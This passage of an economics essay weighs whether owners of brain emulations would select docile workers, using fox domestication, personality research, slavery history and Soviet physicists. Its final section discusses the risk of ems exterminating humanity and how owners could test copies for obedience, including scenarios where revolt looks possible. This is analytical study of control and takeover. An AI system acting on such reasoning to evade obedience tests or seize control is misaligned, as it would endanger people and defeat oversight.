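Trut estimates that genes account for about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response. Parents chosen as strictly as hers would be about 1.75 standard deviations tamer than average, so each generation should gain about 0.6 standard deviations. Ten generations would gain about 6, if the genetic variation lasted that long, making the average fox as tame as the tamest in a billion at the start. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how modest gains add up when breeders can repeat the selection.

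A copy inherits everything that makes its original docile, including the effects of upbringing, so heritability (*h*²) is in effect 1. An employer who finds someone 3 standard deviations above average in docility gets all 3 immediately, but choosing again from the same scans gains nothing more. The closest equivalent to breeding in an em economy would be the repeated training and copying that Shulman describes. That could in principle make a clan more docile than anyone ever scanned, but nobody knows how far experience can change an adult's temperament.

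### The dispute over the foxes

Belyaev's founding foxes came from farms and were already tamer than wild ones, according to Trut (1999). People often describe his experiment as if it had started with wild animals. Dugatkin (2018), for example, writes of "what amounted to a population of wild foxes" in *The silver fox domestication experiment*.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. The island's foxes were unusually friendly, and in 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Belyaev then favoured exceptionally calm animals when he picked his founders. Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, examined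 maternally inherited DNA from 369 farm foxes and found only North American lines, most consistent with eastern Canada, which supports the Canadian origin.

Most of the argument since then has been over whether breeding for tameness also produces floppy ears, patchy coats and other features common in domestic animals. Lord and colleagues point out that many of these features had appeared on the Canadian farms before Belyaev's experiment. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, report two replies. Melinda Zeder argued that finding such features in the founders can't rule out that domestication produces them, and Wright and colleagues thought Lord's team had defined the features too narrowly.

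None of this casts doubt on the change in temperament. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ in heritable ways, and they explain the speed of the change by genetic variation already present in the founders. So breeding also depends on the starting pool. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up. Breeding can still go beyond the founders, because it combines genes in one animal that were scattered among many.

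The foxes are also an imperfect model of docility, because Trut's team bred them for friendliness and never tested whether they would obey. In 1974 Trut moved into a house with an elite vixen called Pushinka. One evening Pushinka heard a stranger approaching, ran at him and barked like a guard dog. He was the night guard, and she stopped when Trut spoke to him calmly. Trut saw this as doglike loyalty, but Pushinka had acted without instructions, which an employer might not want workers to do.

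The fox experiment offers only limited evidence about whether tameness reduces ability. Dugatkin reports that the tame foxes can follow a person's gaze as well as dogs do, which wild foxes can't. But Trut says that several tame foxes escaped for days and all came back, and that they probably couldn't have survived in the wild. Gleeson and Wilson note that smaller brains are common in domestic animals, but they attribute the changes these animals share mainly to captivity's disruption of mating and reproduction, not to selection for tameness.

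Livestock breeders can avoid the trade-off in the table by crossing animals. A farmer can cross a placid cow that gives little milk with a nervous herd that gives plenty, and over several generations breed cows that are both placid and productive. An employer choosing among scans can't combine two people in this way.

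## What research on personality says about docile workers

An employer who can't combine one person's obedience with another's skill has to hope that some docile people are already good at their jobs. Psychologists have compared many workers' temperaments with their performance and pay, but they mostly measure five broad traits that don't include docility.

Noba's *Personality Traits*, an introductory text, describes the Big Five traits. People high in openness are imaginative and interested in new ideas. Those high in conscientiousness are organized and dependable, those high in extraversion are sociable and talkative, and those high in agreeableness are sympathetic and polite. People high in neuroticism are nervous and insecure, and psychologists call the opposite trait emotional stability. Someone who scores high on a trait should show it in different situations and over many years. An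 employer would want to know whether a worker has this consistency before making many copies of her.

Each of the five broad traits includes narrower ones. Agreeableness includes trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness, and only compliance is much like obedience. *The structure of phenotypic personality traits* defends the five traits as a way of organizing the countless differences between people, not as a complete description of anyone. Docility must be one of the narrower traits, but it isn't obvious which broad trait it belongs under. Macmillan's *The Big Five Personality Trait Dimensions*, a textbook table, puts "conforming" at the low end of openness and doesn't mention it under agreeableness.

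### Where docility fits

Hanson reported on Overcoming Bias that psychologists group "docile" with "submissive, dependent, pliant" under passivity, which he learned in 2016 while reading about slavery. Passive people tend to be more neurotic and, to a lesser extent, more agreeable and less open. He thought only the agreeableness would make them more productive in most jobs. Neurotic people get less done, and whether low openness matters depends on the job.

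If he is right, an employer who looks for docile people will get many anxious ones. Research on dependency, the tendency to lean on others for help and approval, supports him. Dependent people tend to be more neurotic and less open, extraverted and conscientious, though all these correlations are small to moderate.

Research on the word "docile" itself gives a different result. Psychologists have worked out which traits go with hundreds of English adjectives from how people use them to rate someone's character. For each of seven of these words, the table shows the two traits that fit it most closely and how strongly the word matches the pair, where 1 would be a perfect match.

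| Word | Main trait | Second trait | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docile | Low extraversion | Low openness | 0.29 |
| Meek | Low extraversion | Low openness | 0.49 |
| Submissive | Low extraversion | High agreeableness | 0.44 |
| Compliant | Low extraversion | High agreeableness | 0.22 |
| Acquiescent | Low extraversion | Low neuroticism | 0.21 |
| Obliging | High agreeableness | Low extraversion | 0.38 |
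| Cooperative | High agreeableness | High conscientiousness | 0.57 |

None of the seven words is associated mainly with neuroticism, and "acquiescent" tends to go with low neuroticism, as do words like "tranquil" and "placid". Hanson's description therefore fits dependent people better than docile ones. A docile clerk may do as she is told and need none of the reassurance that a dependent clerk may ask for all day. An employer would much prefer the docile clerk, and could screen out anxious candidates if he had enough to choose from.

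In these ratings, docile people are above all quiet and unassertive. That is a drawback in jobs such as sales, where employers would want workers who obey them but stand up to customers.

The figure of 0.29 for "docile" is also low. Squaring it shows that the two traits account for about 8 per cent of the variation in who gets called docile. Some of the rest is noise, because single-word ratings are unreliable. But an employer who knew a candidate's scores on these traits would still know little about whether she would follow orders.

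### Agreeable people aren't necessarily obedient

Most of the evidence on work concerns agreeableness, so its value here depends on how closely agreeableness resembles docility. *Assessment of dependency, agreeableness, and their relationship* reports that four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, had found no consistent link between agreeableness and dependency. The researchers suspected that the usual tests ask mainly about healthy forms of agreeableness, so they rewrote the questions in a standard test to make agreeable answers describe a problem. A question of this kind might ask, for instance, whether someone trusts people so readily that they take advantage of her. With the altered questions, agreeableness correlated with dependency as expected.

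A person who scores high on an ordinary test of agreeableness may be kind and trusting without being a pushover. In *Identification and measurement of a more comprehensive set of person-descriptive trait markers*, Wood, Nye and Saucier (2010) compared people's descriptions of themselves with their scores on three tests of the Big Five personality traits. Between 455 and 653 people took each test. Agreeableness had correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 with describing oneself as kind-hearted and caring, but only −0.27 to −0.33 with describing oneself as "radical, rebellious".

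Agreeable people also don't see themselves as less independent than others. Saucier and Goldberg asked 694 adults in the Pacific Northwest to rate themselves on many adjectives. A group of words such as "independent" and "adaptable" had a correlation of −0.02 with agreeableness, compared with 0.25 for emotional stability and 0.36 for openness. This is weak evidence, because people who chose one of the words often didn't choose the others. But Ines, the pharmacist who refuses to release a dangerous dose, could plausibly score near the top for agreeableness.

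Saucier and Goldberg's results are also relevant to Caplan's claim that it is silly to discuss the religiosity of ems. Describing oneself as religious was only weakly related to any of the five traits, with the highest correlation, 0.17, being with agreeableness. An employer who chose agreeable people would therefore get slightly more religious workers, and would have to screen for religion separately to get nonreligious ones.

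### Performance

The broadest evidence comes from *Agreeableness and Its Consequences* (Wilmot and Ones, 2022). According to a University of Arkansas press release, the paper summarizes 142 meta-analyses, which cover more than 1.9 million participants in roughly 3,900 studies. Agreeableness had a desirable effect on 93 per cent of 275 variables.

That percentage measures only how often agreeableness helped, so a tiny benefit counts the same as a large one. Many of the variables also matter less to an employer than to the worker or her friends, but some concern work. Agreeable people put effort into their jobs, especially when they can help or cooperate with others, and they are more likely to follow rules and less likely to quit.

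An em employer might value these benefits differently. An employer who owns his workers gains nothing from their reluctance to quit. Teamwork could matter more than it does today, since many em workers would be copies of a few people, and copying one quarrelsome person could produce a million quarrelsome colleagues. Rule-following is the benefit closest to what Caplan expects employers to look for, and in this research it goes along with hard work.

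Wood and colleagues' data suggest another reason why employers might lose little by choosing obedient workers. People who described themselves as rebellious tended to be less agreeable and less conscientious, with correlations of −0.27 to −0.33 for conscientiousness. An employer who avoided rebels would therefore tend to get more organized and dependable workers. But dependent people also tend to be less conscientious, so the result depends on how the employer tests for docility. A questionnaire about wanting approval would select different people from a trial in which candidates carry out tedious instructions.

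The illustration of the trade-off in selecting for docility used a correlation of −0.3 between docility and ability. Nothing in Wood and colleagues' results suggests that agreeable people are that much less able. Agreeableness had correlations of 0.04 to 0.27 with describing oneself as competent, and of −0.08 to 0.16 with describing oneself as "intelligent, smart". But these are self-ratings. Modesty is part of agreeableness, and modest people might underrate their abilities, so the true correlations could be higher. Docility might also go with lower ability even if agreeableness doesn't.

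### Pay

Agreeable people still earn less. *Do Nice Guys-and Gals-Really Finish Last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) found this in four studies, with a larger gap for men. *Being the Nice Guy Will Cost You $10,000*, an ERE article for recruiters, reports that three of the studies used surveys covering about 10,000 workers over 20 years. The gap between agreeable and disagreeable women was $1,828, and the gap for men was far larger, as the article's title suggests.

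Agreeable people could earn less even if they produce just as much, because pay also depends on how hard a worker bargains and on what her managers think of her. Suppose two accountants each bring in 100,000 a year. One asks for a raise every spring and earns 70,000, while the other waits to be offered one and earns 60,000. The second accountant ranks lower by salary, but she makes her employer 10,000 more.

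Judge and colleagues' fourth study suggests that evaluators' attitudes account for part of the gap. Students acting as personnel managers considered candidates for an entry-level job that could lead quickly to management. The candidates differed only in how agreeable they were, yet the students were less likely to recommend the agreeable ones for advancement. Judge and colleagues interpret this as a backlash against agreeable men for not behaving as people expect men to. The students might instead have thought that managers need to be tough. Either way, they judged the candidates from descriptions, without seeing how they performed at work.

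An employer of ems could rely less on such impressions, because he could run copies of both candidates for a year and compare their work. Choosing the modest accountant would save him much money only while em wages were high, because once wages fell, neither candidate would have much to bargain for.

The findings on pay matter more for who would be scanned first. If Hanson's first volunteers resemble today's high earners, they will be less agreeable on average than the general population, especially the men. An employer looking for a docile scan might do better among people who have been passed over for promotion.

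Agreeable people seem to do better outside work. The British Psychological Society notes that agreeable people in Judge and colleagues' third study were more satisfied with their lives, had stronger social networks and felt less stress. This is another reason not to equate agreeableness with the passivity Hanson describes, which is associated with anxiety.

### Creativity

Agreeableness has little to do with whether people consider themselves creative. In Wood and colleagues' data, its correlations with "creative, imaginative" ranged from −0.06 to 0.15, while those for openness ranged from 0.39 to 0.72. So docile people might be less creative because they tend to be less open, not because they are more agreeable.

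To get an idea of the size of this effect, suppose that docility has a correlation of −0.3 with openness, and that openness has one of 0.5 with creativity. If docility affects creativity in no other way, the correlation between the two is −0.3 × 0.5, or −0.15. People who pass a docility threshold of 2 standard deviations average 2.37, so their average creativity is

$$-0.15 \times 2.37 \approx -0.36.$$

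That is a noticeable loss for the group, but about 36 per cent of these docile people would still be more creative than the average person. An employer who needs only one scan could look among them. Finding someone both extremely docile and extremely creative would probably be harder.

These figures come from self-reports, and people can feel creative without being able to design a good engine. I also assumed the link between docility and openness. Docility might do more harm among the most original people than the calculation allows, because someone who drops an unfashionable idea as soon as her supervisor objects may never find out whether it works.

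Employers may not want all the creativity they could get. Hanson (2006), in *The Myth Of Creativity*, argued that most people are inclined to be more creative at work than is productive. He thought the innovations that matter most are millions of small changes to everyday procedures, which people think of while doing their ordinary work. People already produce far more suggestions than anyone could pursue, and the biggest surplus is in big ideas. Competition for credit makes this worse, because people neglect good ideas that came from elsewhere. Both he and his graduate students had to learn to be less creative than they wanted to be.

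If so, an employer may lose little by copying a bookkeeper who has few ideas of her own, and may gain if she spends the time she would have spent on ideas keeping the books. Hanson's argument weakens the case against docile ems in the kind of jobs Caplan has in mind, though Hanson made it ten years before their dispute and for other reasons.

Innovation depends partly on having many different people. Hanson points out that several people tend to invent things like the steam engine independently, so losing one visionary would make little difference. But in an em economy, an employer who replaces a million different workers with copies of one person loses every visionary among them. Other companies might still have some, but if they all copy the same few docile people, there may be nobody left to come up with the invention.

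Copying also makes each small improvement more valuable. If somebody finds a way to save 1 per cent of a bookkeeper's time, a company with a million copies saves the work of 10,000 of them. The copies don't have to be inventive themselves, because the company could hire a few inventive people to study the work and have the docile copies adopt whatever they recommend.

The few inventive workers would still need to know what goes wrong. Hanson wrote that society needs people who focus on important problems, pick out promising ideas and tell the right people about them. A docile bookkeeper who spots a flaw in a form might fill it in as instructed without telling management.

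### Judgement

Creativity and judgement are different abilities. Ines can recognise a dangerous dose without having original ideas, but she also has to say so and hold her ground when the physician insists. Docility could interfere with any of these steps, and correlations between agreeableness and pay or self-rated creativity don't help much in predicting which ones.

Docility needn't stop people from speaking up. An employer can order his workers to report anything that looks wrong, and a docile worker will carry out that order like any other. She may even report more than an ambitious colleague who worries that criticism will hurt his career. But if she is timid as well as docile, as Hanson's account of passivity implies, she might be too nervous to tell a superior that he is mistaken. An employer would do better with someone both calm and docile, and the pairing of "acquiescent" with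 emotional stability suggests that such people exist.

Even when a worker speaks up, it isn't always worth the time. Let *q* be the share of orders that are mistaken, *n* the chance that the worker notices a mistake, and *L* the loss if nobody stops it. Let *f* be the chance that she objects to a perfectly good order, and *D* the cost of the delay. If her manager withdraws every mistaken order she objects to, then having a worker who speaks up gains the employer, on average for each order,

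$$q\,n\,L - (1-q)\,f\,D.$$

Suppose one order in 100 is mistaken, and a worker objects to half of the mistaken orders and 5 per cent of the good ones. If a needless objection costs 5 and a mistake costs 50, the objections save about 0.25 per order and cost about the same, so the employer is no better off than with a worker who says nothing. If a mistake costs 50,000, as it might in a pharmacy, a worker who speaks up is worth about 250 per order.

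Holding one's ground matters when the manager doesn't listen. Suppose the physician in the pharmacy example heeds nine warnings out of ten. A docile pharmacist who always gives the warning then preserves nine tenths of the value of her judgement. Preserving the last tenth, about 25 per order, requires a pharmacist who is willing to refuse, as Ines is. If the physician heeds only half the warnings, a docile pharmacist costs the hospital 125 per order.

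Copying makes it more important that somebody catches mistakes. If a manager sends the same faulty instruction to ten different clerks, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

If one clerk has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a problem, ten copies of that clerk, started from the same state and given the same papers, will probably all notice it or all miss it, so the chance that at least one notices stays close to 20 per cent. The same would be true of copies of a stubborn clerk. But a company that replaced a mixed workforce with one docile scan would lose both the workers who notice different things and the workers who make a fuss.

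Having a few stubborn people check orders before they reach the docile workers could restore some of this protection. A hospital might run a thousand docile pharmacists and have one stubborn pharmacist, Ines, check their orders. She would catch a dose that is dangerous for anyone, but might miss one that is dangerous only for a particular patient, because she can't see the patient.

### Which jobs

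Most of the workers in this research were free to leave their jobs. Someone who hated taking orders could find a job that suited her better, so a survey might show her performing well even if she would do very badly under a manager she couldn't escape. Docile people may also look worse than they are, if managers have kept them out of jobs they would have done well. The research describes ordinary people, so its correlations may not hold for the extreme personalities an employer would look for when choosing a scan.

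With those cautions, docility probably has almost no downside in jobs where the instructions are complete and mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, such as copying figures from one form to another and much routine bookkeeping. Docile people might even do these jobs better, since they would spend less time arguing for improvements their employer doesn't want.

Docility is probably only a slight disadvantage in jobs such as looking after patients on a quiet ward, where agreeable people's readiness to help is useful and a supervisor is close by. The disadvantage grows quickly if the supervisor leaves, because a docile nurse alone on a night shift has to decide what her instructions would have been, and obedience doesn't help her do that.

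Docile people tend to be unassertive with everyone, which is a problem in sales and negotiation. A purchasing agent who always accepts her manager's decisions may also accept the supplier's price. The employer could look for someone who defers only to him, but that trait is closer to loyalty than to docility.

The trade-off seems greatest in jobs where a worker has to find something nobody has asked for, or stop something a superior wants. A drug researcher may need to pursue an idea her whole department has rejected. An auditor is useful only if she will report what managers would rather hide, so a chief executive who buys a docile auditor may not discover his mistake until the company has lost money.

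## Whether coerced workers do skilled work well

A company that needs an honest auditor or a brilliant drug researcher could copy the best person it can find, however stubborn she is, and threaten her until she works. The company has little reason to accept a less able scan for the sake of docility if threats produce good skilled work. But if threats make the work worse, it needs someone who will do it without them, either because she is docile or because the company rewards her enough.

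Caplan's comparison of docile and defiant slaves needs one more term to allow for this. Let *v* now be what a defiant worker would produce willingly, and *t* the share of it that threats can get out of her. As before, *k* is the cost of coercing her and *l* is what the owner loses by choosing a docile person instead. He prefers the docile scan when

$$l < k + (1-t)\,v.$$

Suppose a defiant worker's full output, *v*, is worth 100, coercing her costs 10, and a docile worker from a small pool of volunteers produces 17 less. If threats get her full output, the owner does better to coerce her, because he loses 10 rather than 17. If they get only 90 per cent of it, he loses 20 by coercing her and does better with the docile worker.

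### Four ways to hold a worker

In his survey of slavery, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate rights, and describes four ways of dividing them. Under full control, the owner holds all three and regularly threatens pain to get work that people hate, such as rowing a galley, digging silver or picking cotton. Under mixed control, the worker decides many details, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some income or status. Domestic slaves often worked this way, as did slaves who could easily escape or do damage.

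In the third arrangement, debt, the worker owes a fixed sum or a share of her earnings but mostly chooses her own job and home. Slaves in southern American cities commonly paid their owners a mixture of these two payments. In the fourth, ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or her associates, who often borrow to pay him.

Hanson argues that the looser arrangements suit complex jobs better because these jobs depend on attention, initiative and creativity. He expects most em jobs to be complex. He also thinks mixed control and debt would work about as well among free people, so employers would gain little from slavery.

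But an owner can loosen his control without giving up ownership. He could let an enslaved lawyer choose her own cases and hours while he takes 90 per cent of her fees. If Hanson is right about complex jobs, the owner wouldn't torture her, but he might well keep her enslaved. He would also have less use for docility, since he would be spending little on coercion.

### What the boss can see

Hanson's *Oarsman Pay Parable* explains the trouble with threats by imagining a boss who wants his oarsmen to row hard. If he can watch each man, he can whip the slackers. If he sees only the speed of the ship, he has to punish everyone or no one. If he sees only when the ship arrives, the weather may have affected the arrival time more than the rowing did.

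To put numbers on this, suppose slacking saves a rower effort that he values at *e*, and punishment costs him *P*. He rows hard if slacking raises his chance of punishment by enough:

$$(p_{slack} - p_{work})\,P > e.$$

A boss who catches half the slackers and never punishes a hard worker needs a punishment only a little worse than 2*e*, where *e* is how unpleasant the extra effort is to the worker. If he instead punishes the whole crew for arriving late, and one man's slacking raises the chance of lateness from 50 to 51 per cent, the punishment has to exceed 100*e*. Even a crew that rows as hard as it can will then be punished on half its voyages.

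Poor information is a problem for bonuses too, as Hanson acknowledges, so it doesn't by itself favour rewards over threats. His case against threats depends more on his other points, which are that workers often know things about the job that the boss doesn't, that resentful workers can do damage that is hard to trace, and that fear makes it harder to think.

Caplan expects tests on copies to remove the owner's ignorance. Hanson accepts that owners would know more about an em's general ability, but replies that most of what a boss can't see in a modern job concerns the particular situation. Tests might show that Ines, the pharmacist who refuses dangerous orders, can check 40 prescriptions an hour, but not whether something in a particular patient's chart should have made her suspicious.

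An owner of ems could find out some of that too. He could give ten copies the same chart and punish any copy that missed something the others noticed. Doing this with one chart in a hundred would add only 9 per cent to his computing costs. It would catch a copy that had become careless, but not a weakness or grudge that all ten shared.

Threats can also stop workers from using the judgement their owner wanted. John Hare, commenting on Caplan's reply at Econlib, described employing a man on work release from prison. The man couldn't risk disagreeing with him, because even a baseless complaint would have sent him back to a cell. The man got less done during that time than when he later worked for Hare as a free man. This is one employer's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible. An owner who chose Ines because she speaks up might frighten her into silence. If he instead threatened to punish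 her for mistakes she missed, she might query every dose.

### Stalin's nuclear scientists

Caplan's main evidence that terror works for complex tasks is the Soviet atomic bomb. He told Hanson that Stalin's top scientists worked "in the shadow of death", couldn't flee, and reached their goal quickly. Hanson had pointed out that Soviet and Nazi slaves weren't known for their productivity. Caplan answered that the camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies, whereas Stalin wanted results from his physicists.

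The threats were real. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, was in charge of the project. Lyons, reviewing the historian David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, quotes Holloway's description of Beria touring the institutes and "issuing threats". According to another review, in The New York Review of Books, Stalin and Beria had a list of leading scientists to arrest if the tests failed.

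The Soviet scientists also worked fast. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and they tested a bomb four years later. The American project had taken about as long, and its physicists did not work under threat of execution. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet team knew that a bomb would work and had detailed reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but also worked in a ruined country with much less industry.

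Stalin used rewards as well. He told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to ask for whatever he liked, according to Carnegie Corporation's (1995) account of Holloway's book. Kurchatov kept control of scientific policy, and after the successful test the state gave him and his colleagues many honours. Many of them also believed in the work. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the project to work on the hydrogen bomb, later wrote that they had thought it "absolutely necessary" for a balance in the world.

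The hydrogen bomb is a better test of creativity, because Soviet spies supplied no useful design for it. A group under Yakov Zeldovich produced a first design. Kurchatov asked the physicist Igor Tamm to check the calculations, and Tamm's group concluded that the design wouldn't work. Sakharov then proposed a different one, which the team tested in August 1953. So people working under Beria could still have original ideas and tell colleagues they were wrong. But terror on his scale evidently wasn't necessary, because the team tested a much more powerful bomb in November 1955, nearly two years after the state executed him.

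These people also had money, honours, authority and a cause, so it is hard to say how much the fear contributed. The history shows that gifted people can do excellent work for a man who might kill them, but not that they would have done it for fear alone. Their position was closer to Hanson's mixed control than to full control. An em who drafts insurance contracts would be unlikely to have a cause like theirs.

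The project did use full control elsewhere. Prisoners dug uranium in Central Asia and put up the building for the plutonium reactor near Chelyabinsk. Few of the miners went free, even after serving their sentences.

The physicists' skills also gave them some protection. The authorities suppressed an ideological attack on modern physics because they needed the physicists. When Stalin turned on Jewish doctors in 1952, Jewish physicists on the project were spared, which the physicist Lev Landau credited to the bomb. Ems would have less protection of this kind, because an owner could delete a skilled em and start another copy the next morning, while Stalin could not have replaced Kurchatov that easily.

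### The physicist who complained

Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, used Pyotr Kapitsa's papers to show that the story is more complicated than his reputation in the West for refusing to work on the bomb. A leading scientist who had refused and survived would be useful evidence about how far the threats reached.

Kapitsa was already working under compulsion. He had spent 13 years at Cambridge when the Soviet government stopped him from leaving after a visit in 1934. The authorities built him an institute and bought his Cambridge equipment, but he couldn't do research for two years. He then won a Stalin Prize for a machine that liquefied air and another for discovering superfluidity, and by the end of the war he was running a department whose new plant made about a sixth of the country's liquid oxygen.

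Kapitsa's case supports Caplan up to a point, because Kapitsa was not free to leave the country and still did first-rate science. But he had his own institute and wrote frank letters to Stalin. In the autumn of 1945, as a member of the atomic bomb committee, he wrote twice to complain about Beria. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score, and asked to leave the project.

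Kozhevnikov doubts that Kapitsa objected to building the bomb. Kapitsa complained in his letters that he felt responsible for the work but lacked the power to do it his way, and he may have offered to resign in the hope of getting that power. Stalin let him go in December. By the following August he had also lost his institute and his oxygen department, probably through Beria's efforts. Kapitsa's son told PBS that his father spent seven years doing research in a makeshift laboratory in the country. Kapitsa became head of the institute again in 1955.

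The state lost much of the work that Kapitsa, one of its best physicists, could have done in those years, but the bomb project managed without him. He had wanted it to concentrate on a single method, while Kurchatov pursued several at once and succeeded. A stubborn expert's objections can be wrong, and an employer who removes him may lose less than the expert thinks.

Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, behaved more obediently. He issued the report that led the Academy to dismiss Kapitsa, but a year later he privately asked the director of another institute to hire Kapitsa. An owner who relied on fear would have many workers like Vavilov, who obeyed in public and later quietly undid some of what they had done. A docile worker would be less likely to do that, which is a reason to accept the trade-offs of selecting for docility even when threats produce good work.

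### Jobs that suit pain and jobs that suit reward

The Soviet project put prisoners in the mines and gave its physicists honours. This fits a wider pattern that Fenoaltea (1984) describes in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*. Supervision and pain suit work that mainly needs effort, such as digging, because an overseer can easily see whether someone is doing it. Ordinary rewards suit work that mainly needs care, because carelessness is harder to see and more expensive. Fenoaltea also cites evidence that anger helps people with physical tasks but not mental ones.

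In silver mining at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Many slaves who mined gold in the Chocó region of Colombia gained their freedom. Fenoaltea explains this apparent exception by noting that they recovered gold from loose deposits, which took more care than strength.

He also compares how much harm a careless or angry slave could do. In the American South, the property vulnerable to such damage was worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's value. In a Roman vineyard, planting the vines alone cost about as much as the slave who tended them. On this reasoning, an em's owner should consider how much damage the em could do, which is very little for a clerk copying figures at a company that keeps backups, but far more for Ines, who could kill a patient.

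Skilled slaves were also more likely to get the chance to buy their freedom, though profit doesn't explain every case. John McDonogh, an American slave owner with an unusual scheme for letting slaves buy their freedom, ran a brickyard and construction business staffed by excellent mechanics, though historians had thought he was a planter. He refused $5,000 for a man who could buy himself for $600, which looks more like generosity than good business.

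Owners can also simplify work to make it easier to coerce. The National Humanities Center describes how plantations divided cultivation into simple tasks and had field hands work in step under an overseer or driver. An em's owner might do the same with legal work by having one copy check the dates and another the names. Whether em jobs will be complex, as Hanson predicts, therefore depends partly on whether employers find complex jobs more profitable than simple ones. But somebody still has to divide the work correctly and notice when the pieces don't fit together, and that job is hard to supervise.

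### Profitable for the owner

Hanson leans on the rarity of slavery in history, and he put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected him: they made up at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. Where the main crops suit full control, then, it can organize a large part of an economy. (Hansen also rejects Hanson's treatment of indentured servitude as temporary slavery, and thinks that the share of slaves with white fathers may have been well above Hanson's 1 to 2 per cent.)

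Hansen also corrects Hanson on why owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors. Hanson suggested that credit markets failed or that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen replies that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. That seems to strengthen the second explanation, but lenders who would finance an owner wouldn't necessarily finance a slave. Hornbeck and Logan (2025) note in *One Giant Leap* that enslaved people faced severe obstacles to borrowing against their future earnings.

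Hornbeck and Logan estimate that emancipation brought the United States gains equal to a 4 to 35 per cent increase in productivity. Most of the gain came from ending costs that enslaved people had borne and their owners had not, so the estimate doesn't mean that slaves worked badly or that their owners would have done better to free them.

If *c* is the yearly cost of slavery to an enslaved person and *r* is what her labour cost her owner, including the price of owning her, then freeing *N* people brings a gain of

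$$N\,(c - r).$$

Hornbeck and Logan put *r* at $60 and *N* at 4 million. The size of the gain depends on *c*, which they estimate in three ways. The last column shows shares of American output in 1860, which was about $4.17 billion.

| What *c* includes | *c* per year | Gain as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| The wage free people would need to accept gang labour | $100 | 4% |
| That wage, plus payment for the rest of their time | $180 | about 12% |
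| The value people place on their own lives | $420 | 35% |

For the last row, Hornbeck and Logan value a life at 150 times a free person's yearly income of $40, and convert the resulting $6,000 into a yearly cost at 7 per cent interest. They say such costs are inherently difficult to measure, and none of these figures is precise.

The same calculation shows why owners kept slaves. Each enslaved person, counting children, produced about $60 a year and consumed about $30, which left roughly $30 for the owner. Coercion made enslaved people produce more cotton and did them terrible harm. After emancipation, they chose to work less, and agricultural output in the slave states was a third lower in 1880 than in 1860.

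Economic theory points to the same conclusion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who uses force to make workers accept terms they would otherwise refuse. In the model, coercion always raises effort and is always inefficient for society as a whole. These results don't show whether a frightened researcher will have good ideas, because trying hard isn't the same as thinking well. They do suggest that competition wouldn't protect ems from coercion merely because it harmed them more than it benefited their owners.

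### Paying for docility or for goodwill

If threats work poorly in skilled jobs, employers might select for docility instead, but they could also pay workers. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argues that employers would make docility a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. In that case, he argues, either the rebellions or the extreme docility needed to prevent them would put slaves at a big disadvantage to free workers, so most ems wouldn't be slaves.

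This assumes that selecting for extreme docility greatly reduces output. An owner with a huge pool of candidates might lose only about 5 per cent, and preventing even occasional sabotage could justify that. If the loss were that small, owners would do better with free workers only once wages had fallen almost to the cost of hardware.

Copying would also let owners look for exceptions to the historical pattern. A reader of *Oarsman Pay Parable* asked why anyone would bother with torture when he could copy whichever ems did best in a given environment. That environment could include threats, and a superb engineer may exist who works just as well when afraid. Fenoaltea's theory wouldn't rule her out, since it explains how owners managed workers they couldn't choose from a whole population and copy. But she would still resent her owner and have the skill to hurt him, so he has no reason to choose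 her if he can find an equally good engineer who is docile.

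## Whether docile ems would keep humanity safe

Docility would help protect an owner's business from a resentful em engineer. Caplan claims that it would also protect humanity from a population of ems who vastly outnumber humans and live through millennia in one human year.

Without docility, the danger could be large even by Hanson's estimate. In October 2016 he and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum whether robots would eventually dominate the world. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant to say "at most" and wasn't sure what he had actually said, so the figure is a ceiling rather than his best guess. Spread over 102 em generations, it comes to about 0.35 per cent per generation. That is not far below the 0.5 per cent per generation behind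 Caplan's own figure of 40 per cent, though his figure covers expropriation, which people could survive.

Docility would remove most of that risk only if employers could recognize docile ems, the ems stayed docile, and the people they obeyed meant humanity no harm.

### Testing the copies

Caplan wants owners to test a few dozen copies to find out how much work an em can do. They could test obedience in the same way, by giving copies orders they are likely to hate, but a few dozen trials wouldn't be enough. If each trial has an independent chance *p* of provoking disobedience, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is

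$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the chance of disobedience in each trial is 8 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 36 trials is still about 5 per cent, so an owner who sees 36 obedient copies can't confidently rule out disobedience in one case out of 12. Under Caplan's assumptions, the rate would need to be something like one in 10,000 per generation, and ruling out anything worse takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Copying makes this practical, because if each trial lasts a day, a thousand copies running at human speed could finish in a month.

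The formula assumes independent trials, though, and giving identical copies the same order doesn't produce them, so thirty thousand repetitions would reveal little more than the first. The owner has to vary the situation, and above all include some situations where revolt looks possible.

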